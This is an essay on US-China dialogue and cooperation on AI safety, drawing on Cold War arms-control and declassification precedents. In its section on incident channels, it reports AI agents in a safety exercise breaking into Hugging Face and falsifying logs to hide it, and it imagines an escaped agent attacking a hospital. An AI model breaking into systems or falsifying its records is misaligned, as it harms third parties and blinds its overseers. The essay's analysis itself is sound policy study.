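The Americans shared the principle behind warhead locks and the reasons for using them. They kept secret the codes, the circuit designs and the way a lock connects to the rest of the warhead, because those details could have helped someone bypass an American lock or learn how an American bomb worked. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks. It is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons for not trusting generals with usable weapons.

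A lock also makes a nuclear weapon more useful, because a government that trusts its locks can move weapons closer to the front and keep them readier to fire. Alignment methods have the same drawback, since they make an AI system more useful to whoever controls it. In 1962 American officials feared an unauthorized Soviet launch more than a Soviet arsenal under reliable control, and given that judgement, disclosing the lock technology made sense.

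The precedent only partly applies to AI. Soviet engineers already knew how to build a bomb, so the idea of a lock gave them much of what they needed. In AI safety, the broad ideas are mostly public. Every serious laboratory knows it should test whether a model hides its abilities. The difficulty lies in details such as how to draw those abilities out, which a developer would be more reluctant to share. But the American disclosure was one-way and required no joint team, visas or trust in the Soviet Union, and governments could still share some AI safety findings in the same way. The NSA and its partners did so in October 2026 when they published practices for containing runaway AI agents, whether or not they had foreign readers in mind.

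### The explosions of 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment went much further. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it, and Ronald Reagan's administration later said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Its evidence came from seismometers far from the Soviet test site. Shock waves travel more efficiently through the rock under that site than under Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests would overestimate the size of Soviet ones. Seismologists argued for years over how much to correct for this.

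In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to try out the measuring methods together. Soviet specialists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface send electrical pulses down it thousands of times a second to measure how much is left. The faster the cable shortens, the bigger the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismometers, and the experiment used both methods.

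Each side let foreign specialists bring instruments onto one of its most secret sites, and each disclosed the size of five earlier tests so that the other could calibrate its seismometers. They did not share the designs of the bombs. Because a cable so close to a nuclear explosion can also pick up signals that reveal how the bomb works, the two governments agreed beforehand on what the equipment could record, and the hosts could examine the equipment.

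In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, later credited the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment with starting the friendships that let American and Russian laboratories work together to secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

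Security officials can support joint technical work as well as warnings and hotlines. But two conditions made joint work easier in 1988. The leaders had accepted a limit and disagreed only about how to check it, which gave the specialists a question they could answer with evidence. Each country had also carried out hundreds of tests, so neither could learn much about building bombs by measuring one more test. The United States and China have agreed on no comparable limit for AI, and each still has a lot to learn from the other's best systems.

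### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American officials came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. They discussed the risks of advanced AI, but the Americans also complained about China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden.

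In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, because the United States had already made the same commitment alongside Britain and France in 2022, and China had never claimed a right to leave the decision to a machine. The two sides also could not check each other's compliance without seeing each other's nuclear command systems, which a nuclear power is very unlikely to show a rival.

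The talks resumed under Donald Trump. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed to a new round on AI safety after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, though they announced few details. Officials in both countries had become more worried in April, when Anthropic released an earlier Mythos model that was unusually good at cyberattacks. Fear of this capability seems to have helped restart the talks, but it also contributed to the American decision in June to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

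The first session took place in the United States in September. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described it as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN.

During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the dialogue as an exchange of views on "AI-related risks and benefits" and set the next round for November. The American account was similar, but the White House claimed both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid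 AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua continued to call it AI. In the same announcements, the two governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Officials who handle tariffs also run the AI dialogue within the trade consultations, so part of it looks like ordinary bargaining on the Copenhagen scale. But Mitrany wanted to keep this kind of bargaining away from technical work.

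In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging such practices in any depth would go well beyond a hotline and into safety research, but a two-page summary of published methods would also fit the phrase.

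Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first promise would require a person to take part every time software picks a target for a drone, but the second might allow the drone to choose for itself, as long as nobody counts the strike as major.

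VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included the pledge. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the pledge would work or who would monitor it. The Chinese version was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

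Even a clear rule might achieve little on its own. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an opponent, and that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. An officer who approves a recommendation every few seconds is involved in each decision without having time to judge it.

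It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, still gave November as the date. In it, Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December there was no public sign that the officials had met. They may have met quietly or postponed the round, perhaps until Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

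The military talks are better documented. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A group that tries to prevent dangerous encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the summit. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress was slow because American officials disagreed about it.

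### New chip restrictions in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers data centres outside China, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power from chips they could not buy. The dispute over chips had worsened that month after Nvidia's head resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy.

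Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent heads the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so the same official was both discussing shared dangers with China and limiting the computing power it could use. He saw no contradiction between the two, telling CNBC that the human-control agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

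China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but the summit went ahead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's unusually warm welcome and notes that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. This counts against a simple version of the barrier thesis, in which a new security measure would have ended the talks. But Xi also had reasons to stay friendly that had little to do with AI safety. A trade truce was due to expire on 10 January, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought Beijing wanted Trump's help in stopping further export controls. If the AI dialogue is part of a larger bargain, it could end when the bargain does. In the same report, William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January.

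The rule could also directly hinder safety work. Researchers from both countries could use a shared computing cluster to test a model without sending it abroad. But a Chinese company that logged in to run its half of the test would be using restricted chips remotely, which the rule is meant to prevent. Officials could grant an exception, but they would first have to decide that the safety benefit justified setting a precedent.

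Trump used his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to reject "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but admitted that it had some bad elements that people had to watch. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. These statements are consistent if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies. That position would allow an incident channel, but not an international agency with its own powers, like the ones Mitrany and, in 1946, the United States proposed.

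Some American supporters of the talks value them mainly as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" at an event that Chow covered. She argued that a country that stops talking to China loses sight of where Chinese AI is going, what its weaknesses are and how to exploit them. This is a strong argument to put to a sceptical senator, but Chinese officials can read it too, and a delegation that expects the other side to look for weaknesses will prepare answers that give nothing away. The talks may then continue for years without either side learning much about safety.

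### What an incident channel would need

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the planned AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Unlike a nuclear explosion, an AI incident can begin without anyone noticing, and its cause may be uncertain long after the damage is visible.

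Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks on its own. The agent escapes the test and breaks into the network of a hospital in Wuhan, forcing it to turn patients away. An official in Washington can warn Beijing only if someone at the company has noticed the escape and told the government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

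Companies can find it hard to notice the incidents they would have to report. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. OpenAI says it realized on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. A reporting duty would not have helped during that week, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

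Existing reporting duties are poorly suited to this purpose. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. But the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no role in diplomacy with China. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, which would probably cover the hospital. They might not cover a failed escape attempt by a laboratory's model, although the other country might learn more from that case.

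The governments would also have to agree on when to call. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as serious physical or economic harm. The Wuhan hospital case would meet both thresholds, while an agent that copied files from a university server would meet only Triolo's. A low threshold could produce a stream of minor notices, each giving a rival some information about a company's failures. With a high threshold, a warning might come only after the damage was obvious. In September the White House did not specify which kinds of incident would count.

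In Wuhan, an attack by an escaped agent may look exactly like an American intelligence operation. Washington would use the channel mainly to tell Beijing that it was an accident, but a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same message. Chinese officials would want evidence of what happened, such as the company's logs and the agent's instructions, and people on both sides who could interpret it. Triolo suggested that technical staff could work through the existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. The Chinese staff would probably need to be based in a ministry, since CnAISDA is a coalition without its own laboratory. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly, which would leave the technical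 staff very little time.

Triolo also expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning about the hospital might have to name the software flaw that the agent exploited, so that other hospitals could fix it. American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the flaw secret for their own use. They would also expect the Chinese state to use a particularly good flaw, because Chinese rules have required companies since 2021 to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Negotiators of the Joint Verification Experiment faced a similar problem and agreed beforehand on what the instruments could record. The two sides could likewise agree in advance on a short form that gives the time, the systems affected and the steps to stop the damage, but leaves out how the model works.

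A channel helps only if both sides answer. China broke off several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing was using the channels to express displeasure, so they were least available when a misunderstanding was most dangerous. Triolo was more hopeful that an AI channel could stay useful when tension is high. One modest argument for the lower threshold is that a line technical staff use every week for small matters would probably be harder to cut than one ministers use twice a year.

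### Security as a motive and as a limit

One reading of these cases is that fear for national security makes rivals cooperate. American officials told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks because they feared Soviet accidents, and Washington and Beijing returned to AI talks after seeing what a model could do in a cyberattack. Sears expected claims about the nation to prevail over claims about humanity, but officials who cared only about the nation could have supported every exchange described here. Security officials also have the authority to approve such exchanges. A professor who wants to share a testing method with a Chinese colleague has to worry about export rules, whereas a treasury secretary with the president's support can put the exchange on an agenda.

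The other reading is that security officials will cooperate only to prevent a crisis, leaving out research that might prevent the accident in the first place. The experts VOA consulted expected the dialogue to produce incident notification, but not technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that such a race complicates talks on cooperation. Joint research is left mostly to universities and unofficial dialogues between scientists.

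The first reading explains fairly well why the talks exist, and the second describes what they have produced so far. But the Joint Verification Experiment is a problem for the second reading as a general claim, because the scientists who lowered cables beside a Soviet bomb were doing joint technical work as employees of weapons laboratories. They had an agreed limit to check, which the AI negotiators lack. The AI talks may therefore be narrow less because of security framing than because no commitment requires engineers to work together. Rivalry could also explain the narrow scope, since two competitors might guard their best research even if neither had ever called AI a security matter.

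The Shenzhen pledge could provide such a commitment if the governments wanted it to. To take it seriously, each would have to define a major military action and find a way to show that a person had approved one, without revealing its command systems. Nobody currently knows how to do this well, so specialists from both countries would have a reason to work together on verification research, which is easier to separate from strategic capability than most safety topics.

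Alignment has no such route into the talks, because no agreement between the two governments depends on whether a particular training method works. A government that worried enough about a rival's AI getting out of control could still do what McNaughton did and announce a useful finding. But for most other research on keeping AI systems under control, neither government's security officials have yet shown that they want a partner.

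## Fields that were partly released from security control

Security officials have at times released part of a field and kept control of the rest, without first having to decide that the whole field was harmless. In 1958 the American and British governments declassified research on fusion power while they went on guarding the hydrogen bomb, which also gets much of its energy from fusion. By 2000 the US government had stopped treating most commercial encryption as a weapon, although the NSA kept its own codes secret. Since 2020 the US government has allowed American engineers to share some technology with Huawei, a Chinese company on a US security blacklist, when they work on telecoms standards.

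### Fusion power

The US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Act restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would not harm national security. Congress also banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until effective international safeguards existed, and the 1946 talks failed to produce any.

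Some of the scientists who had built the bomb doubted that close control could work for long. In November 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman advised the army that such control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would "weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (2001) traces the Soviet programme to a government decision of 5 May 1951. The Soviet authorities guarded the work so closely that one physicist who had contributed to it effectively lost permission to continue. American secrecy was almost as tight. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999) records that by 1955 officials had disclosed only the government's interest in fusion power and the locations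 of the American programme, Project Sherwood.

Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, broke the silence on fusion research on 25 April 1956 with a lecture at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research centre. He described experiments in which Soviet physicists sent huge electric currents through gas, and warned that the neutrons they detected did not prove they had achieved thermonuclear fusion. ITER, the international fusion project in France, finds no satisfactory explanation of his motives in archives or memoirs, but thinks he probably believed that no single country could solve the problem of fusion. There is also some evidence that he enjoyed showing his hosts how advanced Soviet science was.

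A week after the lecture, a British MP asked whether his own country's scientists could now release equivalent information, according to Hansard (1956), the record of parliamentary debates. On 16 May the minister R. A. Butler told the Commons that the lecture did "not necessitate any special acceleration" of declassification.

The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1228* (1956), the minutes of a session on 25 September, records a three-to-one vote to seek British agreement to a partial release of fusion research. The commissioners would declassify basic research but keep secret whatever was critical to building a reactor. Harold Vance said the purpose was to let more scientists contribute, which would raise the chance of a major discovery.

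The chairman, Lewis Strauss, voted against. He and another commissioner, Willard Libby, disagreed about the effects of a precedent, the government's 1945 publication of the basic theory of gaseous diffusion (a way to enrich uranium). Libby believed the publication had improved the American process, while Strauss thought the Russians had probably developed theirs from the published theory, and both could have been right.

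The line drawn in 1956, which protected a lead in reactor technology, did not last. In January 1958 British and American teams published fusion results together in *Nature*, and the British results seemed to show success. Within months Harwell's scientists found that most of their neutrons came from another process, and that they had made the mistake Kurchatov had warned about. On 30 August, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, Strauss himself joined the head of the British delegation in announcing that their governments had completely declassified fusion-power research. The Energy Department's record dates full declassification to 1959, perhaps because the formal guidance came later.

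Officials could release research on fusion reactors while keeping weapons secret because a bomb and a reactor treat the fuel very differently. In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic explosion squeezes dense fuel, which burns in a tiny fraction of a second. The main reactor designs of the 1950s used magnetic fields to hold a gas far thinner than air, and the gas kept escaping. Learning to contain it would have taught a physicist very little about setting off a bomb. A working fusion reactor would give off neutrons that could make plutonium for weapons, but nobody was close to building one, and fission reactors already made plutonium. Officials later found it harder to release research on compressing fuel pellets with lasers, because that process has more in common with a bomb.

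By early 1960, scientists from the two rival blocs were comparing fusion results openly, though they were not building a machine together. Time (1958) reported that the Soviet Union had also agreed to make its experiments public. Scientists from eleven countries submitted 109 fusion papers to the Geneva conference, 65 of them American and 14 Soviet. Kurchatov prepared another talk on Soviet results for a visit to France in March 1960, but died that February.

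### Cryptography

Governments had long treated cryptography, the science of codes, as a military matter. In the United States, the NSA employed most of the experts, and export law listed encryption alongside munitions. But much of the field is mathematics, which academics can do without a security clearance. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a tapped line.

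The following year an NSA employee warned the IEEE that a conference presentation by Hellman's group could break export law. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the warning as unofficial. Hellman spoke anyway, in place of two students whom Stanford's lawyers thought were at greater legal risk.

The government also used patent law. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later he received a letter invoking a 1951 law on secret inventions and forbidding him to disclose the principles to anyone except federal agents, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Officials withdrew the order in 1978 after protests.

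The NSA then asked for a law to limit publication but did not get one. The Encryption Compendium, an online guide to the history of encryption policy, attributes this to the policy aims of Congress and the Carter administration. The agency settled for voluntary review, in which researchers could submit papers before publication and were free to refuse any cuts it requested. Davida objected even to this. A researcher who declined had less to lose than a developer who declines to take part in the 2026 scheme for frontier models, because the researcher usually had no product for the government to block.

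Voluntary review left the export rules in place, and in the 1990s they became a commercial problem. Companies wanted to sell software that protected credit card numbers on the web, but the government would readily approve exports only if the encryption was weak. A typical limit was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to break one such key in eight days by trying possible values. Each extra bit doubles the work needed to break a key this way, so software companies could strengthen their encryption at very little expense, and foreign customers could buy stronger encryption from other suppliers.

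Researchers also challenged the encryption controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish the code of an encryption program without a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that his code was speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The court then set the ruling aside to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before a final decision. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

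In 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a technical review, and let people post publicly available source code if they notified the government. Commercial pressure probably contributed more than the lawsuits to the looser rules on products, and less to those on published code. Some controls remained, including those on sales to embargoed countries, and the NSA kept its military codes and codebreaking methods secret.

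On the Copenhagen scale, this release was the most political of the three. Professors, companies and civil-liberties lawyers publicly challenged the government's case and judges heard the dispute, whereas the fusion commissioners had debated their release in private.

The release involved no agreement with China or Russia, but it later let scientists in rival countries improve each other's security. In 2005, Wang Xiaoyun of Shandong University and two colleagues published an attack on SHA-1, an NSA-designed method used to check whether a file has been altered. American officials urged agencies to move to stronger methods and later held an open international competition to design a new one. Americans benefited from Wang's work without anyone having to approve a joint project.

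The NSA continued to influence the field after security controls were loosened. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) refers to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which revealed in 2013 that the agency could defeat basic privacy safeguards on the web. Foreign users had reason to question whether the standards they had adopted were secure.

### Telecoms standards and Huawei

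A telecoms standard is a set of technical rules that lets one company's phone work on another company's network. Engineers from competing firms write most of these rules together, and by 2019 Huawei was one of the largest contributors to the standards for 5G mobile networks. On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. A conversation can count as a transfer of technology under the export licensing rules, so an engineer could break the law by answering a question in a meeting.

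IEEE's short-lived ban on Huawei reviewers shows how hard the limits were to judge. In guidance of 22 May 2019, IEEE (2019) allowed a listed company to attend public conferences, submit papers and buy journals. The company could not see other people's manuscripts before acceptance, join closed technical meetings or order an IEEE mug from the United States. Siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reported, citing Xinhua, that the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division. IEEE replaced the guidance on 2 June. The new version let employees of listed firms edit and review again, and allowed the mug to be sent to an employee's home.

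The rules for standards work took five years to settle. A temporary licence of May 2019 covered 5G standards, but the U.S. Department of Commerce removed that provision in August because it thought the existing rules were sufficient. Companies were less sure, and in June 2020 the department let them share low-level technology with Huawei for standards work. The department's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* describes this as a return to the earlier position for standards only, "not for commercial purposes". But other companies on the Entity List attended the same meetings, and American firms could not always tell which company an attendee worked for.

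The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), issued by the office that runs export controls, extended the permission to organizations across the whole list. It set three conditions:

1. The technology or software is low-level, meaning that it faces either no specific export control or only an anti-terrorism one, or else it is for cryptographic functions.
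2. The company shares it as part of work on a standard.
3. The participants intend to publish the standard.

An American engineer who meets the three conditions needs no licence to explain to a standards committee how her company's radio deals with interference, even with a Huawei engineer in the room. She probably does need one if she tells him the same thing over dinner because he might buy her company's chips. The exemption depends on what they are doing and whether the result will be public, so neither government has to decide that he is trustworthy.

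The 2022 exemption still did not cover the provisions under which officials had listed more than 400 organizations since June 2020. One organization expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) declared that qualifying exchanges were not subject to the export rules at all. It also clarified that the exemption covered work on published standards, including checking whether products meet them.

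Industry and standards bodies asked for these changes, and officials defended them as security policy, arguing that if Americans stayed away, other countries would write the standards. One commenter on the 2022 rule said that a listed company shut out of the process might not disclose security flaws it found. The rivals kept working together, but American officials wanted American engineers to take part mainly to keep Huawei from prevailing in debates over the standards.

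The same exemption could matter for AI. As written in 2024, it would probably let an American developer talk to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence about a common format for reporting test results, if the technology was low-level and all the participants intended to publish the format. It would not cover a joint experiment that was not meant to contribute to a standard, or a model too tightly controlled to count as low-level. In 2022 the bureau asked companies whether the exemption was broad enough for AI, but the question concerned American leadership in standards, not safety.

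### Which conditions recur

| | Fusion power | Encryption | Telecoms standards | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the release | Reactors, not weapons | Commercial products and public code, not state codes | Low-level technology for public standards | Fairly clear for reporting formats, poor for tests of dangerous abilities |
| Cost of keeping control | Fewer scientists on a hard problem | Lost sales and weaker protection | Less influence over the rules | Slower research and missed warnings |
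| Who pressed for release | Scientists and commissioners | Academics, companies and lawyers | Companies and standards bodies | Mostly researchers |
| What rivals already had | Similar experiments | Their own mathematicians and products | Leading equipment makers | Similar published methods, but different unreleased models |

In all three cases, people could argue that control was hurting the country that imposed it. Vance wanted more physicists, software companies wanted foreign customers, and the Commerce Department wanted Americans to take part in the discussions. An official could accept these arguments and still see the Soviet Union or China as a threat. Abiri makes the same kind of argument for AI safety when he points out that dropping safeguards leaves a country open to biological attack. But the harm is harder to see in AI safety, because nobody can count the accidents that a joint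 test would have prevented.

AI safety also lacks a large industry that loses money when Americans and Chinese cannot work together. Encryption companies that could not export lost sales, and a chip maker absent from a 5G committee risked making a product incompatible with the network. But an AI developer that never compares its tests with a Chinese laboratory's may not notice any loss that year. This could change if customers abroad began to demand models that meet a common safety standard, because companies would then have a reason to lobby for the kind of exemption telecoms firms won.

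The courts would help with only part of the problem. Bernstein wanted to publish his own work, and a safety researcher with a finished paper is in a similar position. But a right to publish does not give anyone a visa or access to an unreleased model, and security rules now affect safety research most in these two areas.

The fields also differed in how long their release took. Fusion research was open about seven years after the Soviet programme began, and the telecoms exemption took five years to reach its 2024 form. Cryptographers waited more than two decades from the NSA employee's warning to the reforms of 2000. An exemption that takes five years to negotiate could arrive after the models it was meant for have been replaced several times.

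All three of these cases ended in release, so they make release look easier than it is. Research on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes, became more restricted. Some of this work was unclassified in the late 1950s, but in 1960, two years after the fusion announcement in Geneva, the US government classified its centrifuge research and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb if it runs for longer, so officials could not draw a line like the one between a magnetic reactor and a weapon. A test of whether an AI model can help someone make a virus has much the same problem, while a format for reporting the results is closer to a telecoms standard.

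## Taking AI safety work out of the security domain

A format for reporting test results could be removed from security control even if almost everything else in AI stayed under it. Someone would still have to decide how to remove it and who would look after it afterwards. Wæver generally prefers desecuritization, but he thinks some dangers are bad enough that responsible people ought to securitize them, and that no principle can identify those dangers in advance. He regards both taking an issue out of the security domain and keeping it there as political choices that someone has to answer for.

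### Four ways out

In 2012 Lene Hansen, who had earlier studied technification with Nissenbaum, described four forms that desecuritization can take.

Change through stabilization is the form Wæver had in mind when he wrote about détente. Two sides keep their conflict but accept each other as legitimate, and they gradually stop treating ordinary contact as a danger. For AI safety, this would mean that Washington and Beijing accept that both will go on building powerful systems, while meetings between their test engineers become routine. Bessent's November speech leaned this way. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he wanted the two countries to show that competition and responsible leadership can go together. The drawback is that stabilization leaves the existing order in place. Détente required Western governments to respect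 the security interests of communist rulers. Stabilization in AI would require both countries to accept the race, so it would offer little to anyone who thinks the race is the main danger.

Replacement occurs when one issue leaves the security domain as another enters. Turkey, for example, stopped treating its relations with Syria and Iran as security matters while northern Iraq was becoming one. In AI, terrorists and criminals could replace the rival's laboratories as the security threat. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that after the Beijing summit in May, Bessent promised a protocol for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". A common enemy gives both governments a reason to work on safeguards, but it also gives security officials a reason to restrict access to models and tests, which would keep out foreign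 researchers as well as terrorists.

Rearticulation goes further, because the parties settle the grievance behind the threat. Denmark fought two wars over its southern border in the nineteenth century. A 1920 referendum and later policies for the minorities on each side largely ended the dispute. The equivalent for AI would be a verified limit that left neither country afraid of the other's systems, and no such limit is in sight.

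In silencing, people stop mentioning the issue. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, international agencies and their local partners described female soldiers as victims and camp followers. Male fighters still counted as a threat to the peace, so they received money to help them return to civilian life, but the women did not. If officials stopped talking about AI safety, some restrictions on it might lapse, but so might the budget for testing.

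Hansen also suggests that it might make sense to move an issue straight from security to technical administration if it is so heavily securitized that any public debate would make it a security issue again. This is close to what Mitrany wanted. Her example is HIV/AIDS. If an affordable cure let officials treat it as routine disease management, campaigners might prefer to keep quiet and protect the funding. But she also points to Yugoslavia, where the postwar government repressed the subject of wartime massacres between Serbs and Croats, and politicians in the late 1980s used the memories to rally supporters.

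Joint work on AI safety will probably need a mixture of stabilization and replacement, since rearticulation is out of reach and silencing defeats the purpose. Routine practices, such as the nine-month visa or the extra form, add a difficulty because they were never announced in a speech that a president could retract. Hansen proposes bringing such practices to public attention, so that politicians have to defend or curb them. The protests over the NeurIPS submission rules worked in much this way.

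### Describing AI harms as managed risks

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to talk about AI in terms of risks instead of threats, and eventually to handle it through ordinary policy. Some risks never go away, so officials would plan for them permanently. Drug and aircraft makers already report on their tests without a declared emergency. If officials treated AI faults the same way, a regulator would decide whether to approve a joint study of them, and would have no particular reason to consider espionage.

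*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) gives a different reason to expect this to help. People with no direct experience of something will accept almost any claim about how dangerous it is, while familiar commercial tools and published research are harder to present as threats. A researcher who wants a Chinese partner might therefore do better to talk about an agent that deletes the wrong files than about superintelligence. But familiar tools become easier to present as threats as they grow more powerful.

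Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that risk language can also spread a vague and permanent sense of insecurity and lead people to police themselves. They think it has limits too, because a government that wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably have to securitize AI first.

The bigger weakness for cooperation is that two governments can use the same words and do different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China and finds "rhetorical convergence and operational fragmentation". An American official who promises to manage AI risk may mean voluntary tests by companies, while a Chinese official may mean compulsory registration. The same study treats talk of existential and systemic risk as a securitizing move, so calling a danger a risk will not reduce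 alarm if the risk described is human extinction.

### Keeping to subjects that give little away

Another proposal is to limit the subjects of cooperation rather than change the language used to describe AI. Bucknall and colleagues rated areas of safety research for risk and found the least in verification and shared protocols. They also distinguish collaboration, in which the parties work together, from coordination, in which each pursues a common goal separately. Coordination needs far fewer permissions than collaboration.

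Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a looser kind of cooperation that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the risks for its own security reasons, whatever the other does, and contact between them helps both do so more effectively. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If a technical exchange looked too risky, the two sides could limit themselves to discussing their general approaches to testing.

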